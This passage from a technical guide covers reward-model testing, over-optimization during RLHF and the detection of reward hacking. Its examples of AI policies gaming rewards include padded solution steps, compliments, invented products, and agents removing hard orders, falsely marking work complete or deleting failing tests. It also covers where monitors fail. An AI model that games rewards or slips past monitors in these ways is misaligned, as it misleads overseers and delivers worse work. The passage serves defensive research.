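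The models' stated reasons suggested why. In one illustration, someone says that they froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the kind response to the clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the kind response has bullet points. A policy trained against a reward model that favors bullet points will learn to write them. Lai and colleagues call a correct choice with an unsound reason "spurious correctness". On comparisons from HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, and Qwen3-14B for 40%.

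Across the reward models used for training, policy quality had a correlation of 0.38 with ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 and 0.92 with accuracy that counted only choices with sound reasons. Both figures are uncertain because they come from a handful of reward models whose ordinary accuracy varied little (73% to 76% on HelpSteer3). Several of those models had also been trained to give sound reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini. Reading a few dozen explanations for correct choices is still a quick check, though only for reward models that write explanations.

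*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate with policy quality much better than other benchmarks' scores, both when the reward model is used to choose among responses and when it is used for PPO. Its criteria for a good response are those of a particular user, so a developer with different users would need different criteria.

Accuracy is a poor predictor partly because it counts every mistake equally, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out. Misranking two responses the policy will never write does no harm, but overvaluing a phrase it can add to any answer may do a great deal. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite research showing that the spread of a reward model's scores on the policy's own responses also affects training. If the scores hardly differ, the policy gets little signal even when every ranking is right.

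### Changing the style while keeping the content

Developers can run a perturbation test on a reward model, using the same kinds of edits they use to test an AI labeler. They edit a response without changing its quality, such as by adding length or formatting, and measure how much the score changes.

RM-Bench builds this idea into a benchmark. It pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and writes both in plain and elaborate styles. In its easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong response has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* gives these accuracies:

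| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

When style and correctness conflict, the first model does worse than a coin toss. Its average of 67.6% hides this.

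Length is the best-known of these cues. In 2024, Chen, Zhu and colleagues tried to remove its influence with ODIN, a reward model with two outputs. They trained the sum of the outputs to predict the labels, and added loss terms that pushed one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. They then discarded the length output and trained the policy on the other. This works for a cue that a developer can identify and measure beforehand. It also assumes that length should carry no information about quality, which is false for questions that need a long answer.

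Developers still often deal with length outside the reward model. Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the third model in the table, and added a penalty that grew linearly with response length. Some protection was sensible given the 22-point gap between that model's easy and hard scores, but a length penalty doesn't address headings or bold text.

### A stress test for step-by-step scores

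Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, ran a more controlled version of the test on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. A language model wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers had it insert a plausible error into the middle of half of them. They then edited the solutions in three ways:

- adding redundant steps that restate or recheck earlier ones
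- reordering steps that don't depend on each other
- adding confident phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition"

None of these edits should change whether a solution is correct. Three annotators checked this on 500 edited solutions. The reasoning remained valid in 96.4% of the padded solutions and 98.9% of those with confident phrases, but in only 88.7% of the reordered ones. Shihab and colleagues excluded the invalid cases they found. Some invalid cases probably remained among the unchecked solutions, and a reward model should score those lower.

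The study measured the inflation rate, which is the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% after an edit, and how far the correlation between scores and correctness fell. Padding inflated 47.6% of scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Reordering inflated 32.8% of scores from Math-Shepherd and cut their correlation with correctness from 0.38 to 0.23. The five models had different weaknesses, and a model's performance on unedited solutions poorly predicted how well it withstood the edits.

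A developer needs both measures. If an edit raised every solution's score by half a point, the correlation would not change, but a policy could still gain half a point by making the edit.

Padding works through simple arithmetic when the score is an average over steps. If m added steps have an average score of s, and the original k steps have an average of r, the total changes by

m / (k + m) · (s − r)

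If a reward model scores four good steps of a solution at 0.9 and one wrong step at 0.1, the average is 0.74. Adding five restatements scored at 0.9 raises the average to 0.82, although the wrong step is still there. Scoring a solution by its worst step would close this loophole, as long as the padding didn't change the scores of the original steps.

### Applying the test to ordinary responses

The 10% threshold doesn't work for a reward model trained on comparisons, because its scores have no natural zero. A response whose score stayed at −4 would count as inflated, since −4 is greater than 1.1 × −4 = −4.4. Comparing the change in score with the typical score gap between preferred and rejected responses is better.

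Suppose that gap is 1.2 points and an opening compliment ("What a thoughtful question!") raises the score by 0.3 on average. The compliment is then worth a quarter of the typical difference in quality. To see how many decisions it changes, the developer can add it only to the worse response in each held-out pair. If accuracy drops from 78% to 70%, the compliment reversed the ranking in 8% of pairs.

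People need to check a sample of the edits, as they did for EST-PRM. Changing "this may help" to "this will help" makes an answer more confident but can also make it false, so adding "clearly" is safer. Shihab and colleagues also tested neutral filler and fully random reordering as controls, which help show whether a reward model responds to a particular cue or to any change to the text.

Such tests are easy in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer. It is harder to say how much an edit should change the reward in ordinary conversation, where some users may like a compliment. The developer has to decide how much each such cue should count before testing it, preferably after asking people to compare the edited and unedited versions.

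### How training data affect the reward model

Random label errors mostly shrink the gaps between scores. If people prefer response A with probability P and a share e of the labels is then reversed at random, the data show A winning with probability

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P)

With P = 0.9 and e = 0.15, this is 0.78. The best-fitting gap in the Bradley-Terry model falls from 2.2 to 1.3, but A still scores higher. With enough data, random errors preserve the order of the responses as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. This fits Wu's finding that reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. However, a KL penalty that suited a reward model trained on clean labels will constrain the policy more when the rewards differ less.

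Systematic errors can reverse the order, however many labels there are.

The training data affects which skills a reward model learns. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public collections and found that Skywork's data helped most with safety and staying on topic, while the Tulu data helped most with factual accuracy. Combining the two gave a higher average score than either alone, whichever base model they started from. For mathematics, the base model mattered more than the data.

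Careful data selection can greatly improve a reward model. Skywork's 2024 reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the developers assembled 40 million comparisons, of which 26 million passed a process combining human checks with AI labeling. The new reward model built on the same base scored 86.5%, and a variant trained on the 40-million-pair set scored 93.5%. A version with 1.7 billion parameters beat the best earlier 70B reward model on average across seven benchmarks.

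### An acceptance test

No study has established pass marks for a reward model, so the thresholds here are only starting points.

1. Collect at least 300 new comparisons for each kind of task, using responses from the policy that is about to be trained. Have two people label each pair, estimate the label error from their agreement, and require a corrected accuracy of 80% on every task.
2. Calculate accuracy separately on pairs where the shorter or plainer response is better. Reject the reward model if it is more than 10 points worse there.
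3. Add padding, formatting, compliments and confident phrases to 500 responses. Reject the reward model if any unwanted edit raises the average score by more than a tenth of the typical gap between preferred and rejected responses.
4. Have the policy write 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts. People then compare the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen one, without knowing which is which, and should clearly prefer the highest-scoring one.
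5. Run a short pilot of reinforcement learning and have people compare the policy before and after. Lai and colleagues' two reward models looked alike until the researchers trained with them.

The first four checks cover text that the policy already writes, plus a few edits that someone thought of. They reveal little about rare outputs that reinforcement learning could make common.

Suppose one response in a million from the starting model has a quirk that the reward model overvalues by 1.5 points. A test on 1,000 responses has about a 0.1% chance of including one. But at β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of such a response by e^15, or about 3.3 million. If all other responses earned equal rewards, about three quarters of the policy's output would then have the quirk.

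A real training run stops short of the ideal policy and can only reinforce responses that the policy generates. Still, a run over Rufus-Air's 75,815 prompts with 16 rollouts each would produce 1.2 million responses, and we would expect about one of them to show the quirk. The policy may also learn the quirk gradually if a milder, more common form already earns slightly more reward.

Developers can look for such outputs in advance. For example, they can train another model to find them, as in Adversarial Reward Auditing, or check where several reward models disagree, though neither method finds every flaw.

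## Watching for over-optimization during training

Tests before training miss some flaws in a reward model, so developers also have to monitor the training run. The reward rises both when responses improve and when the policy exploits a flaw, so developers need other measures of quality to tell the two apart. The most trustworthy measures are slow or expensive.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimization with people would take a huge number of labels, because they would have to judge the policy repeatedly as it changed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. Then they trained smaller proxy reward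 models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and optimized against the proxies. Since the gold model could score any response, they could track the gold score throughout optimization.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays the same, writes n responses to each prompt, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Both ways, the gold score rose, peaked and fell as optimization against the proxy continued. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

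Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.4. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where a − b log d − b = 0, so log d = 1.5 and d is about 4.5. It returns to zero where log d = a/b = 2.5.

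| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. Stopping anywhere between a KL of 9 and 36 loses at most 0.11 points, so the exact stopping point in that range matters little, but a developer will also struggle to see the decline when it begins.

The same constants in the best-of-n formula would give a peak at d = 1.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 12 responses. In practice, each method has its own constants. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same effect, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

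Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths the data never covered. Random errors in the proxy wouldn't explain the decline. If the errors were normally distributed noise, unrelated to quality and varying as much as quality does, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of gold reward, so gold reward would never fall.

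Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward held up for longer. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in the conference version of the paper, note that the experiment gives only a lower bound on over-optimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want.

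### Why a developer can't calculate the peak in advance

A real run has no gold score, so there is nothing to fit a and b to. Borrowing them from another run is risky because the peak is very sensitive to their ratio:

KL at the peak = e^(2(a/b − 1))

With a = 1, the gold score peaks at a KL of 20 when b = 0.4, 41 when b = 0.35 and 12 when b = 0.45. Early measurements would hardly help to tell these cases apart, because at a KL of 4 the curves for b = 0.35 and b = 0.45 differ by only 0.14 standard deviations of the gold score.

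Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for a way to set the KL limit from the amount of preference data. They treat optimization as picking the best of many random draws, guided by M comparisons. In their model, the true gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, σ is how much true reward varies between responses, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this ceiling. With p = 1, that point is K = 9.9 for 10,000 comparisons and K = 12.2 for 100,000, so ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only 11%.

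Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70B gold model, smaller proxies and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Plain log M did almost as well, and slightly better in some settings, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The researchers haven't tested it with human preferences or by training a policy, and a developer wouldn't know p. The result is still a good reason to allow less KL when there are fewer comparisons.

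### Reward, KL and style counts

Reward and KL cost almost nothing to log, and a developer should log them separately for each kind of task.

The training reward is more informative when compared with scores from a second reward model that is not used in training. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from that reward model no longer came with higher scores from the other. But if labelers overvalued length throughout the data, both reward models would learn to overvalue it, and their scores would keep rising together.

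KL figures should be labeled as per response or per token. The formulas above use the KL of a whole response, but some training software reports an average per token. At an average of 0.1 per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 20.

A small KL doesn't mean the policy has found no exploit. If a behavior has probability p in the starting model and the policy raises this to q, the change requires a KL of at least

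q · log(q / p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers end with "please verify this", and the policy learns to end 95% of its answers this way because the reward model scores the phrase too highly. This change requires a KL of only 2.0. An exploit limited to a few prompts raises the average KL even less. If the policy always gives a one-in-a-million response on 2% of prompts, the KL is 13.8 on those prompts but adds only 0.28 to the average. Neither exploit would be noticeable in a run whose total KL is 20. KL can also rise harmlessly, for instance when the policy rewords its answers in ways that affect neither reward nor quality.

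The problem could be much worse if a few responses had enormous errors in their reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when the errors are heavy-tailed (extreme values are not very rare), some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. Suppose one response in a million is overvalued by at least 1,000 points. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 from the starting model. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one response in a million would be overvalued by about 4.8 points or more, and the same change would raise average reward by about 0.05 points. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with the harmless, light-tailed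 case, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

Tracking response length and style can reveal problems that KL misses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A developer who counted apologies per thousand responses would probably notice the policy exploiting this long before the KL looked unusual. Headings, bullet points, compliments, refusals and repeated phrases are also worth counting. To find habits nobody thought to count, a developer can list the words and phrases whose frequency has changed most since the start of training. These counts don't show whether a change is bad, since some answers should be longer and some should include an apology. They also don't detect invented facts written in the usual style.

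### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models trained from different random starting points will usually give similar scores to familiar responses but may give different scores to strange ones. A developer can log the spread of the scores or lower the reward when the spread is large. Suppose three models score one response 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 and another 0.5, 2.0 and 4.1. The second has the higher average, 2.2 against 2.0. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives the first response a reward of 2.0 and the second 1.1. Using the lowest score gives them 1.8 and 0.5. Either way, training pushes the policy less toward the second response.

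*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied such ensembles in the gold-reward set-up. Their main weakness, as with panels of AI labelers, is shared errors, because the members are usually trained on the same comparisons. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right, but rising disagreement is a good reason to read the responses involved.

### Outliers in InfoRM's internal space

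Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that compresses each response into a compact internal representation. Its training loss penalizes any information in that representation that doesn't help to predict which response people preferred. Responses that GPT-4 judged to be over-optimized, for example because they were repetitive or far too cautious, tended to lie a long way from the starting model's responses in this internal space. Miao and colleagues turned this into an indicator called the Cluster Separation Index:

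1. Group the current policy's responses into clusters by their position in the space, and find each cluster's center.
2. Measure the distance from each center to the nearest response from the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

If all 1,000 responses belong to clusters whose centers are 1 unit away, the index is 1,000. If 50 of them move to a cluster 40 units away, it rises to 2,950. Because the index is a sum, a developer has to use the same number of responses each time.

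In a run with an ordinary reward model on helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With InfoRM as the reward, it remained much lower. A developer can use InfoRM to monitor a run rewarded by another model, but has to train InfoRM first, because the internal spaces of ordinary reward models didn't show the same pattern. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index lags somewhat and requires running the models on test prompts.

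A newer version is easier to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each response lies from the starting model's responses, allowing for how much those responses vary in each direction. It flags a response if the starting model's distribution gives a distance that large less than a 1% chance, then reports the share flagged. If the method's statistical assumptions hold, about 1% is normal, and 10% would be alarming. Hacked responses were separated from normal ones across four language models and 15 datasets.

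Most of this evidence depends on GPT-4's labels of which responses were over-optimized, and GPT-4 checked for known symptoms. An outlier may also be a response that shows a useful new skill. And if the starting model already flattered users in a fifth of its answers, the policy could flatter them in every answer without producing any outliers.

### Comparing PPO, DPO and an uncertainty penalty

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) followed individual prompts through training instead of relying on averages. The study used 64 prompts and small policies, roughly the size of GPT-2. Abahana compared responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) and counted a change as reward hacking if the reward rose while a Claude model's helpfulness score fell. A second judge, from OpenAI, also scored each response.

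Uncertainty-penalized PPO subtracts a measure of the reward model's uncertainty from the reward. It estimates this uncertainty by running the reward model four times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the scores vary. This takes less compute than training several reward models.

| Training method | Prompt-level changes | Counted as reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 256 | 14.45% |
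| The same, with a small uncertainty penalty | 256 | 11.33% |
| The same, with a larger uncertainty penalty | 256 | 10.94% |
| DPO and imitation-only models | 512 | 0% |

The uncertainty penalty may have helped, but the confidence intervals for both reductions include zero. The DPO result is less impressive than it looks because the policy hardly changed, which left little opportunity for reward hacking. In 418 of the 512 cases, neither the reward nor the judge's score changed.

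The PPO figures may also be very noisy. In the run without a penalty, both the reward and the judge's score changed in 120 cases. If the two had moved independently, about 34 of these would have counted as hacking, compared with the actual 37. Abahana used only one score per judge for each response, so some of the apparent declines could be random variation in the judge. Judging each response several times would help settle this.

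The prompt-level method is still worth copying. In three of the 12 settings, the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking, although some individual prompts did. On one question about tax software, the response changed from recommending TurboTax and H&R Block to recommending two made-up products, "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose by 0.18, while the two judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. Someone who read the responses with rising rewards and falling judge scores would have found this quickly.

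Abahana also tried to predict hacking from the earlier response's scores, length, KL and other features. The model predicted 79% of the cases, but about five in six of its warnings were false. The strongest predictor was a high previous score from the judge, which may partly reflect that high scores have more room to fall. Such a model could help developers choose which prompts to review, but they shouldn't stop a run because of its warnings.

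### What to watch when training with DPO

Basic DPO has no separate reward model and no rollouts, so developers have little to monitor during training, but over-optimization still occurs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As KL increased, win rates rose and then fell, and the formula Gao and colleagues had developed for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well. With loose KL limits, the models performed best after only about a quarter of one pass through the data.

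Within each model size, the win rate had no clear relationship with the usual training statistics, namely the DPO loss and how often the policy's implied reward ranked pairs correctly. A developer who waited for the loss to stop improving could therefore train well past the best checkpoint.

The average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) on held-out preferred responses can be tracked without generating new responses. It starts at zero and usually falls as the policy makes those responses less probable. If the reference model learned to imitate such responses, the average is roughly the negative of the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it is expected to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first improved as the average fell and then got worse. The average can therefore show that the policy has moved a long way,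 but not where win rates peak.

The better approach is to pause every 5% of the first pass through the data, have the policy answer a fixed set of prompts, and apply the checks used for reinforcement learning: KL, length, style counts and fresh comparisons. Training a reward model on the same comparisons, solely for monitoring, also helps. Length needs close attention because the smallest model relied on it much more than the larger ones did, though correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization.

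### Fresh human comparisons

Judgments of the current policy's responses are the most direct check, and they are expensive because small declines require large samples. Suppose people preferred an earlier checkpoint to the starting model 55% of the time, and the true figure for the current checkpoint is 50%, so that all the improvement has gone. For a test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of comparisons per checkpoint is

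(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.55 · 0.45 + 0.50 · 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The two checkpoints together need about 3,100 comparisons, but comparing them directly takes far fewer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the earlier checkpoint 55% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 780 comparisons. At the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023, this costs about $520, though expert labels would cost far more. With only 200 comparisons, the test would detect the decline in quality just 29% of the time.

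Each comparison should use a different prompt, the order should be random, and labelers shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote which response. Repeated tests increase the risk of a false alarm. If the policy's quality never changed, ten independent tests would still have about a 22% chance of showing at least one decline.

Even 780 comparisons can miss an exploit that affects few prompts, so developers need a second, smaller sample of the responses whose reward has risen most since the last check. They can't use this sample to estimate average quality, but it is useful for finding exploits. Each sample should also include some answers that someone can verify, since labelers may approve of persuasive answers that are wrong.

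### A checking schedule and stopping rule

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used simulated training runs to test a rule that stops a run when its score on an outside evaluation has fallen at two checks in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. In the simulation, 60% of the RLHF runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while the rest kept improving.

| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
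|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every run at a fixed point | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The loss was a poor indicator of decline because it leveled off in both healthy and declining runs. Checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, compared with 10% for checks every 15% and less than 1% for checks every 30%.

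Real runs will probably produce more false alarms, because they can level off, whereas the simulated healthy runs improved until the end. If ten successive checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the probability of at least one pair of consecutive declines is 77%. The rule is therefore better used to prompt a human check than to stop training automatically. With 1,000 AI comparisons per check, also requiring a total fall of at least 4 percentage points would remove most of the alarms caused by chance.

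A reasonable schedule for a preference-trained policy, with thresholds that each developer will need to adjust, is:

| When | What to check | What calls for a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | Reward, KL, length, style counts and reward-model disagreement, by task | A sudden change on any task |
| Every 5% of the run | Responses to 1,000 fixed prompts: an AI labeler's comparisons with the starting model, a second reward model and InfoRM's indicator. Someone also reads the 50 responses with the largest reward gains | Two declines in a row totaling 4 points, an exploit that appears repeatedly, or more outliers |
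| Every 25% of the run, and after a serious warning | 780 human comparisons with the best checkpoint so far, plus a sample of responses with large reward gains | People prefer the earlier checkpoint |

Checks at equal step intervals suit PPO without a KL penalty because, in Gao and colleagues' runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of KL, grew at a steady rate. Checks are still needed with a KL penalty. In the same experiments, the penalty acted much like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

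If people clearly prefer the earlier checkpoint in the human comparison, the developer stops training and goes back to it. If they clearly prefer the current one, it becomes the new best and training continues. If the result is unclear, the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice, since it is about as good and has had less opportunity to exploit the reward. A serious exploit is a reason to stop even when the average has improved.

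### Retraining the reward model

Going back to an earlier checkpoint limits the damage but leaves the flaw in the reward model. To keep improving the policy, a developer can have people compare the current policy's responses, add these comparisons to the old ones and train a new reward model. If the policy has learned to apologize constantly, the new comparisons should include pairs of responses that differ mainly in whether they apologize.

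Gao and colleagues' formula gives an optimistic estimate of the benefit. If k rounds of retraining divide the total distance d equally, and a and b stay the same in each round, the gold reward is

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that each new reward model is as reliable around the current policy as the first was around the starting model, and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption over repeated rounds.

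*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds in a controlled benchmark. Over-optimization tended to decrease as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but each round brought a smaller gain. Restarting the policy from the base model each time was reliable, though it limited how far the policy could develop. Policies started from other points often failed to recover from over-optimization in an early round. A developer who suspects that the current policy has already learned an exploit should therefore restart from the base model, even though this discards some useful training.

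Each round requires new labels, another reward model and more reinforcement learning. Labels for a round with 10,000 new comparisons at $0.67 each would cost $6,700. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that collecting more data brings slowly diminishing returns, but their theory assumes that nobody uses earlier results to choose the pairs. Comparisons aimed at a known exploit could be much more useful than the same number of ordinary ones.

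The new reward model has to pass the same tests as the old one, because fixing one flaw can introduce another. For example, a reward model trained on many bad apologies may start to penalize appropriate ones. The new model's scores also have a different zero point and possibly a different scale, so a jump in the reward curve at the switch doesn't by itself show that the policy has improved. Scoring a fixed set of responses with both models shows how the scale has changed and whether the KL coefficient β needs adjusting.

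*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes continuously updating the reward model using the policy's internal states, so that the policy can't keep exploiting a fixed pattern. This could respond to exploitation faster than a new round of labeling. But the internal states contain no new human judgments, so if the original labelers preferred the wrong answers, someone still has to relabel those answers.

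## Detecting reward hacking in model outputs

The checks on a training run mostly use averages, so they can miss a hack that affects few rollouts. A monitor instead gives each rollout a suspicion score, and the developer flags those above a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer scores rollouts known to be honest and finds the score that only a small share of them, such as 5%, exceed. That share is the false positive rate. Recall, the share of hacks flagged, then depends on how well the scores separate hacks from honest rollouts. Researchers often summarize this separation as AUC, the probability that a random hack scores higher than a random honest rollout. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

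Monitors differ mainly in their input, which can be the text of the rollout, the policy's activations while generating it, or the reward model's activations while scoring it.

### AI judges that read rollouts

A developer can use an AI judge before having any examples of hacks, because the judge needs only a prompt and the text. Wong and colleagues described their programming task and reward hacking in general to a large model, Qwen3 235B, without mentioning the task's loophole, and asked it for a score from 0 to 10. Whole-number scores allow only a few thresholds, so the researchers had less control over the judge's false positive rate than over a probe's.

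If the policy reasons in writing before it answers, the judge can read that reasoning too. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, shows the written reasoning of a frontier model that was hacking a code-repair task. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested judges on MALT, its dataset of labeled transcripts from AI agents. Access to the reasoning made little difference to how well the judges detected reward hacking, probably because a hack usually leaves traces in the code.

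Judges often confuse hacking with honest failure, because both can leave a score higher than the work deserves. Kezendirane (2026) tested this in *Hacking or Just Failing?* with an agent that matched orders to delivery records. The agent's visible score was the share of listed orders it had marked complete, so it could cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or marking unfinished ones complete. The 60 runs included 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. With one prompt, a small judge (Llama 3.1 8B) caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. A more capable judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure. The sample is small, but the choice of judge seems to matter more than the wording of the prompt.

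Judges can also miss a hack that their instructions don't name. Kezendirane scripted runs in which the agent added easy, unnecessary orders to the list and completed them to raise its score. Gemini usually described this accurately but flagged none of 5 such runs and then none of 25 new ones, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. The small judge flagged all 25, but for actions that never happened. It is therefore worth asking a judge for a list of unusual actions and their effect on the score, as well as a verdict.

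Showing the judge several rollouts together can help it detect reward hacking. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* tests this on 517 coding transcripts covering 54 categories of exploit. According to Kezendirane, the best model scored 63% when it compared transcripts and 45% when it judged each one alone.

### Probes on the policy's activations

A probe needs access to the policy's internals and labeled examples of hacks and honest work. One simple kind subtracts the average activation on honest examples from the average on hacks to get a direction, then scores a new rollout by how far its activations lie along it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) found that such probes can easily monitor for reward hacking.

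Probes need little extra computation because the policy computes the activations anyway. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for Qwen3-8B's programming work. One of its probes scores every token and averages the eight highest scores. The monitor combines this probe with others and with simple features of the finished files. It reached an AUC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds per check.

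Jiang and colleagues also substantially improved detection by labeling attempts as hacks whether or not they worked. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test, but another test still fails. If the developer labels only successful exploits as hacks, this attempt becomes an example of honest behavior.

Detectors are usually weak on hacks that differ from their training examples. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on data from outside the task of writing biographies, then used it to detect invented facts in them. It caught 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged while the policy was learning to hack. Jiang and colleagues' monitor did much better, partly because its training and test examples came from the same model and the same kinds of programming task. Most of their examples came from prompts that encouraged cheating, because the model took shortcuts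 in only 0.9% of runs under a neutral prompt. The monitor still achieved AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on runs without that encouragement, but that doesn't show it would recognize a new kind of hack.

The threshold can also fail, because a probe with a 5% false positive rate on validation data may flag a much larger share of honest rollouts on a different task, or after further training has changed the policy's activations.

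### Adversarial Reward Auditing

A reward model's activations contain much more information about a response than its final score does, and a classifier can use them to detect reward hacking. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier, called the Auditor. It takes the activations of the reward model's last internal layer as input and outputs A, the probability that a response is genuinely good.

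The Auditor's examples of good responses are the preferred ones from the original comparisons, checked against a separate measure of quality for each task. For examples of exploits, the researchers trained a second language model, the "Hacker", to write responses that score highly but that the Auditor doesn't recognize as exploits. Some of these responses are simply good, so the researchers filtered them with

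S = (1 − C) · G

G = max(0, (R_new − R_preferred) / |R_preferred − R_rejected|)

G is the amount by which the new response's score exceeds the preferred response's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. C compares directions in the reward model's activations, and is 1 if the new response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, and 0 if the directions are unrelated. S is G × (1 − C). Suppose the rejected, preferred and new responses score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so G is 0.67. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.07, and the new response is probably just better. If C is 0.1, S is 0.60, and the new response is a likely example of an exploit. The Auditor's average AUC was 0.82 with this filter and 0.74 without any filter.

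The researchers then froze the Auditor and trained a policy on a gated reward:

gated reward = R · A^γ

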